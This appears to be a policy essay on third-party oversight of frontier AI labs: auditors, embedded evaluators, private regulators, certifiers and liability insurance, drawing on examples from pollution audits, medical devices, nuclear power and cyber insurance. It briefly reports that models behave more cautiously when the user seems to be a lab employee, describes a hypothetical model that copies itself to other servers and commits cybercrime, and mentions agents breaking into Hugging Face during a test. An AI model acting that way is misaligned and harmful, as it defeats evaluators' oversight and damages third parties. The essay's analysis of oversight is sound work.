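A regulator that can't tell whether a developer ran the right tests could leave some of the checking to private auditors, certifiers or insurers. These can pay market salaries and don't need a new law to change a test. They may also get access to several developers' internal models and evidence, which rivals would be unlikely to give one another. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also read non-public evidence about the risk of agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies.

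Money may be less of a problem for auditors than for a public institute. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, almost five times CAISI's budget for the year, though donors may pay it over a longer period.

Private auditors need funding and oversight. METR gave each of the four companies a private report, and the companies could approve which of their non-public evidence it released. METR probably had to accept this to get access.

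### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page document. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

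The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
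| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a board committee meet and check compliance |

All of these promises are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore sign a contract on 31 December, delay the audit until summer, and still keep its promise. The last promise is the weakest, since the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting.

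The accord also does little to spread safety measures, because it covers only the six companies that signed. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open models are good at hacking, did not sign it.

Even for the six, it leaves out most of what would make an audit useful. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. The auditor could also have helped design the controls it is judging.

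Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from strict rules about who qualifies as an auditor. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN has the same commercial interest. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he argues for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

They are right about the undercutting. If a thorough $5 million audit and a superficial $500,000 one both satisfy the accord, a developer that only wants to satisfy the accord will buy the superficial one. Accreditation is a less convincing remedy. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and a rule based on accounting-style credentials could exclude a small team of excellent red-teamers.

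### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026 it brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

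Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was a less obvious fit. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture staff would test its models and safeguards from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

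Accenture as a whole could afford to lose its contract with Anthropic. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue of around $70 billion. Losing the contract might be much harder for the managers of Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work. Accenture also relies on Claude Code, so a damning report on Anthropic would embarrass both companies.

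In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports doubts about embedding auditors in AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but he worries that those who join staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving auditors to another developer every year or two would help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company from scratch.

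Chiodo and Edwards also distrust Anthropic's right to redact sensitive material. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But a serious security finding will often contain information that an attacker could use, so the company would have a legitimate reason to cut some of the most important passages. A regulator with the right to read the uncut report could check whether the cuts were fair.

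Embedding evaluators could even change how the model behaves. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that they tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account might see slightly safer behavior than customers do. Evaluators should therefore repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

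Each new evaluator also gives thieves another target. METR says that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. METR now has employee-like access to a frontier developer, so a breach could expose much more.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence about auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required industrial plants to have their pollution audited and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate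 readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements.

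A similar arrangement for AI would not be expensive. If the six companies in the accord each paid $20 million a year into a fund, the $120 million total would exceed UK AISI's ordinary annual budget. A regulator could assign the auditors, and a public testing institute could repeat some of their tests.

Audits of AI are harder to repeat. In Gujarat, a second team could climb the same chimney and measure again with the same instrument. A second red team can attack the same version of a model with the same computing budget, but it can't easily recheck a judgement that managers take safety seriously. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Assigning auditors at random also requires several competent ones. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the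 development team role for role, and few organisations could assemble even one such team.

### Private regulators

An auditor checks a firm against a standard, but the government doesn't have to write that standard. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private regulators compete to write standards. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for driverless cars, and license private regulators that it believes can achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would then check the outcomes and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

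Competition should reward a private regulator for finding a cheaper way to achieve the same safety, while a ministry has little reason to look for one. The government would have to know what result it wants but not how to get it, as with a performance standard.

Under Dean Ball's plan, certification would be voluntary and would protect AI developers from tort suits over customers' misuse. A developer would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A government commission would license private bodies that had technical credibility and were independent of the industry. To be certified, a developer would have to meet one of these bodies' published safety standards and pass regular audits. The commission would also review the private bodies, and could withdraw a body's licence if it ignored its clients' violations.

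Both plans let firms shop for the easiest certifier, and European medical device regulation shows the danger. A manufacturer there can choose among dozens of private certifiers, and approval from any one of them lets it sell throughout the EU, so a single lax certifier is enough even if most are careful. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant whose design resembled one already recalled for safety reasons, and found a certifier ready to approve it.

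Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to identify lax regulators from their results. This should work for driverless cars, which crash often enough to produce useful statistics, but it works badly for catastrophes. If one regulator's clients together run a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and another's run a 1 in 100 chance, the second still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. To tell them apart, the government would have to judge their tests and near misses, which requires much of the knowledge the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

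Ball's plan gives developers a reason to avoid a bad certifier, because they could lose their legal protection if the certifier lost its licence. How strong that reason is depends on the value of the protection. Suppose a strict certifier would make a developer spend $50 million a year on safeguards, a lenient one would require only $5 million, and the protection is worth $100 million. The lenient certifier would save the developer $45 million a year, so the developer gains from choosing the strict one only if it sees more than a 45% chance that the commission will shut the lenient one down that year. If the protection is worth $1 billion, the threshold falls to 4.5%. A start-up with few assets to lose in court would gain little from the protection, so it would choose the lenient certifier or none.

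The small number of developers makes this worse. If a dozen developers were split equally among three certifiers, each certifier would have four clients and would lose about a quarter of its income when one left. A commission might also hesitate to remove the protection of four major developers at once. A simple safeguard would be to require developers to tell the commission whenever they change certifier and to hand over the old certifier's unfinished findings. Letting the commission assign certifiers might also help, but it would give up most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

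### When an insurer makes firms safer

An insurer has a motive that auditors and certifiers lack, because it loses money if it wrongly decides that a developer is safe. But insurance can make firms more careless, because a firm that no longer pays for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard.

Under the framework in Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes by making insured firms less careful. Insurers can charge careless firms more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them or reject their claims. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

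If an uninsured developer has $1 billion in assets but might do $10 billion of harm to strangers, it takes only the care that suits a $1 billion accident, because it can't lose more. If a law makes it insure against the whole $10 billion, its assets are safe, and its only reason to take care is to lower its premium. How much care it takes then depends on how much of any improvement in safety the insurer notices and rewards.

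| | The developer takes the care that suits an accident of | Risk compared with the ideal, on Shavell's curve |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1 billion | 10 times |
| Premium reflects 5% of the harm prevented | $0.5 billion | 20 times |
| Premium reflects 50% | $5 billion | 2 times |
| Premium reflects all of it | $10 billion | Ideal |

Insurance is better than no insurance if the insurer notices more than a tenth of what the developer's precautions achieve. If the developer had $8 billion in assets, the insurer would have to notice more than four-fifths. If the developer could pay for all the harm itself, even a perfect insurer would only get it to take as much care as it would without insurance. Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for firms close to judgment-proof.

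Trout first looks for problems of this kind, which make firms too careless even without insurance. He finds few when the victims are customers, because customers can leave, and more when accidents are rare, huge and harm outsiders. In one of his examples, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. This sounds less hypothetical than it did in 2025, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test.

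The second step is to ask whether insurers would reduce the risk. Car insurers in the United States have done so by jointly funding an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. A few large insurers could organise this far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could pay for shared safety experiments that no developer would fund alone.

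This is one reason why Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters, and so have a reason to care how the others behave. The mutual would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out. Developers wouldn't buy this cover by choice, so the law would have to require it. Trout warns against a broader mandate for shallow cover of routine risks, since the market already deals with many of those, and insurers competing for customers may charge risky ones too little.

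Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He says the company didn't fund his research, which two nonprofits supported. A mandate could still bring work to specialists like his employer, although a mutual owned by the developers might take some away.

His plan is limited by the size of the cover. Suppose a mutual covers $50 billion, and a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A fair premium would be $50 million a year. If the developer halved the risk, it would save $25 million in premiums, while expected harm to everyone else would fall by $500 million. The developer would therefore have only a twentieth of the right incentive. A monopoly insurer would also have great power, since a developer it refused to cover could not legally operate. A legislature would need to decide who hears appeals against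 those refusals.

Trout's plan also fits badly with Ball's. Insurers care about a harm only if their client may have to pay for it. Ball's plan would remove most of certified developers' liability for customers' misuse, so an insurer would have little reason to check whether a chatbot helps amateurs grow pathogens.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, the closest existing market, gives less cause for optimism. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (August 2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability and insurance have done little to improve companies' computer security, and that AI shares many of the features that made them ineffective. Attackers changed their methods faster than insurers could collect data. Insurers often didn't know which precautions worked, so they couldn't sensibly reward companies for taking them.

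Some insurers relied on questionnaires. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it protected remote access with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. Travelers had asked a good question, but it learned only after a ransomware attack that the manufacturer's servers lacked this protection. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the policy, and the manufacturer agreed to give it up.

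Insurance can also cause the loss of information that would help prevent the next accident. In an earlier study, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often send a lawyer to a company as soon as it reports a breach. The lawyer may tell investigators not to write down their findings, so that people suing the company can't obtain them. OpenAI published a detailed timeline of the Hugging Face breach, but an insurer's lawyer might well have advised against doing so.

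After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication. That helped spread the measure, but the insurers hadn't found it themselves; security specialists had recommended it for years.

Trout's narrow mandate avoids some of these failures. An insurer with only five developers as clients could keep engineers at each one, which an insurer with thousands of small clients can't do. It would have no competitors to undercut it, and if developers were liable without fault, lawyers would have less to gain from hiding what went wrong. But the mandate wouldn't fix the lack of knowledge. If nobody knows whether removing biology papers makes a chatbot safer, a mutual can't set the right discount for doing it, although it would have a good reason to pay for the experiment.

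### What nuclear power did

Nuclear power is the main precedent for Trout's mutual. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers can reasonably offer, which now means $500 million for each large site. No single insurer wanted that much risk, so a group of insurers pooled their money. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress limits the industry's liability to that sum and has promised to consider what to do about any greater loss.

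An operator in Illinois can therefore lose hundreds of millions of dollars because of a badly run plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the operators also had reason to fear that another accident would end the industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors include engineers on loan from other companies. INPO visits and grades every plant about every two years. The operators also own a mutual insurer that covers the plants themselves and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

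The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of an industry inspectorate acting alone. INPO, the industry's inspectorate, criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its chairman and president soon left. The owner gave way only when it faced the NRC's authority as well as INPO's knowledge of the plant.

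American plants became more reliable in the decade after Three Mile Island, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so the improvement wasn't all due to the insurers and INPO. The cap on liability is also a weakness, because a serious accident could easily cost more than $16 billion, and operators don't pay premiums for the excess.

The precedent only partly applies to AI. Utilities that sell electricity in different regions lose nothing by telling one another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and may be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their models. A reactor also stays where inspectors can find it, while anyone can copy an open model and run it elsewhere.

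Collecting the money after the accident would also be riskier. Suppose five developers each promised $10 billion toward the cost of an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe might frighten customers and investors away from all five, so that some couldn't pay when victims needed the money. For AI, collecting more of the money in advance would be safer.

### What insurers will cover

Without a mandate, insurers have been moving away from the largest AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad, applying to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional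 exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

Insurers fear a single mistake that hits many clients at once. A broker at Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a fault in one model that caused thousands of losses at the same time. AI supply chains are usually exposed to such faults because thousands of deployers may rent the same model.

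Smaller and more predictable risks are easier to insure. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a similar policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. AIUC links its cover for AI agents to its own safety standard. Desai reports that AIUC and the main American accountants' body jointly offer a security audit together with certification to that standard, including new tests of the agents every quarter. If the tests are good, this could make a florist's AI sales agent safer, since the florist would not otherwise know what to check.

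Frontier developers have very little insurance compared with the damage they could cause. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of the losses from a trillion-dollar catastrophe. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive could satisfy a law that only required developers to buy insurance, but nobody outside OpenAI would then lose money by misjudging its safety. Trout's mandate would therefore forbid captives that insure only their owner.
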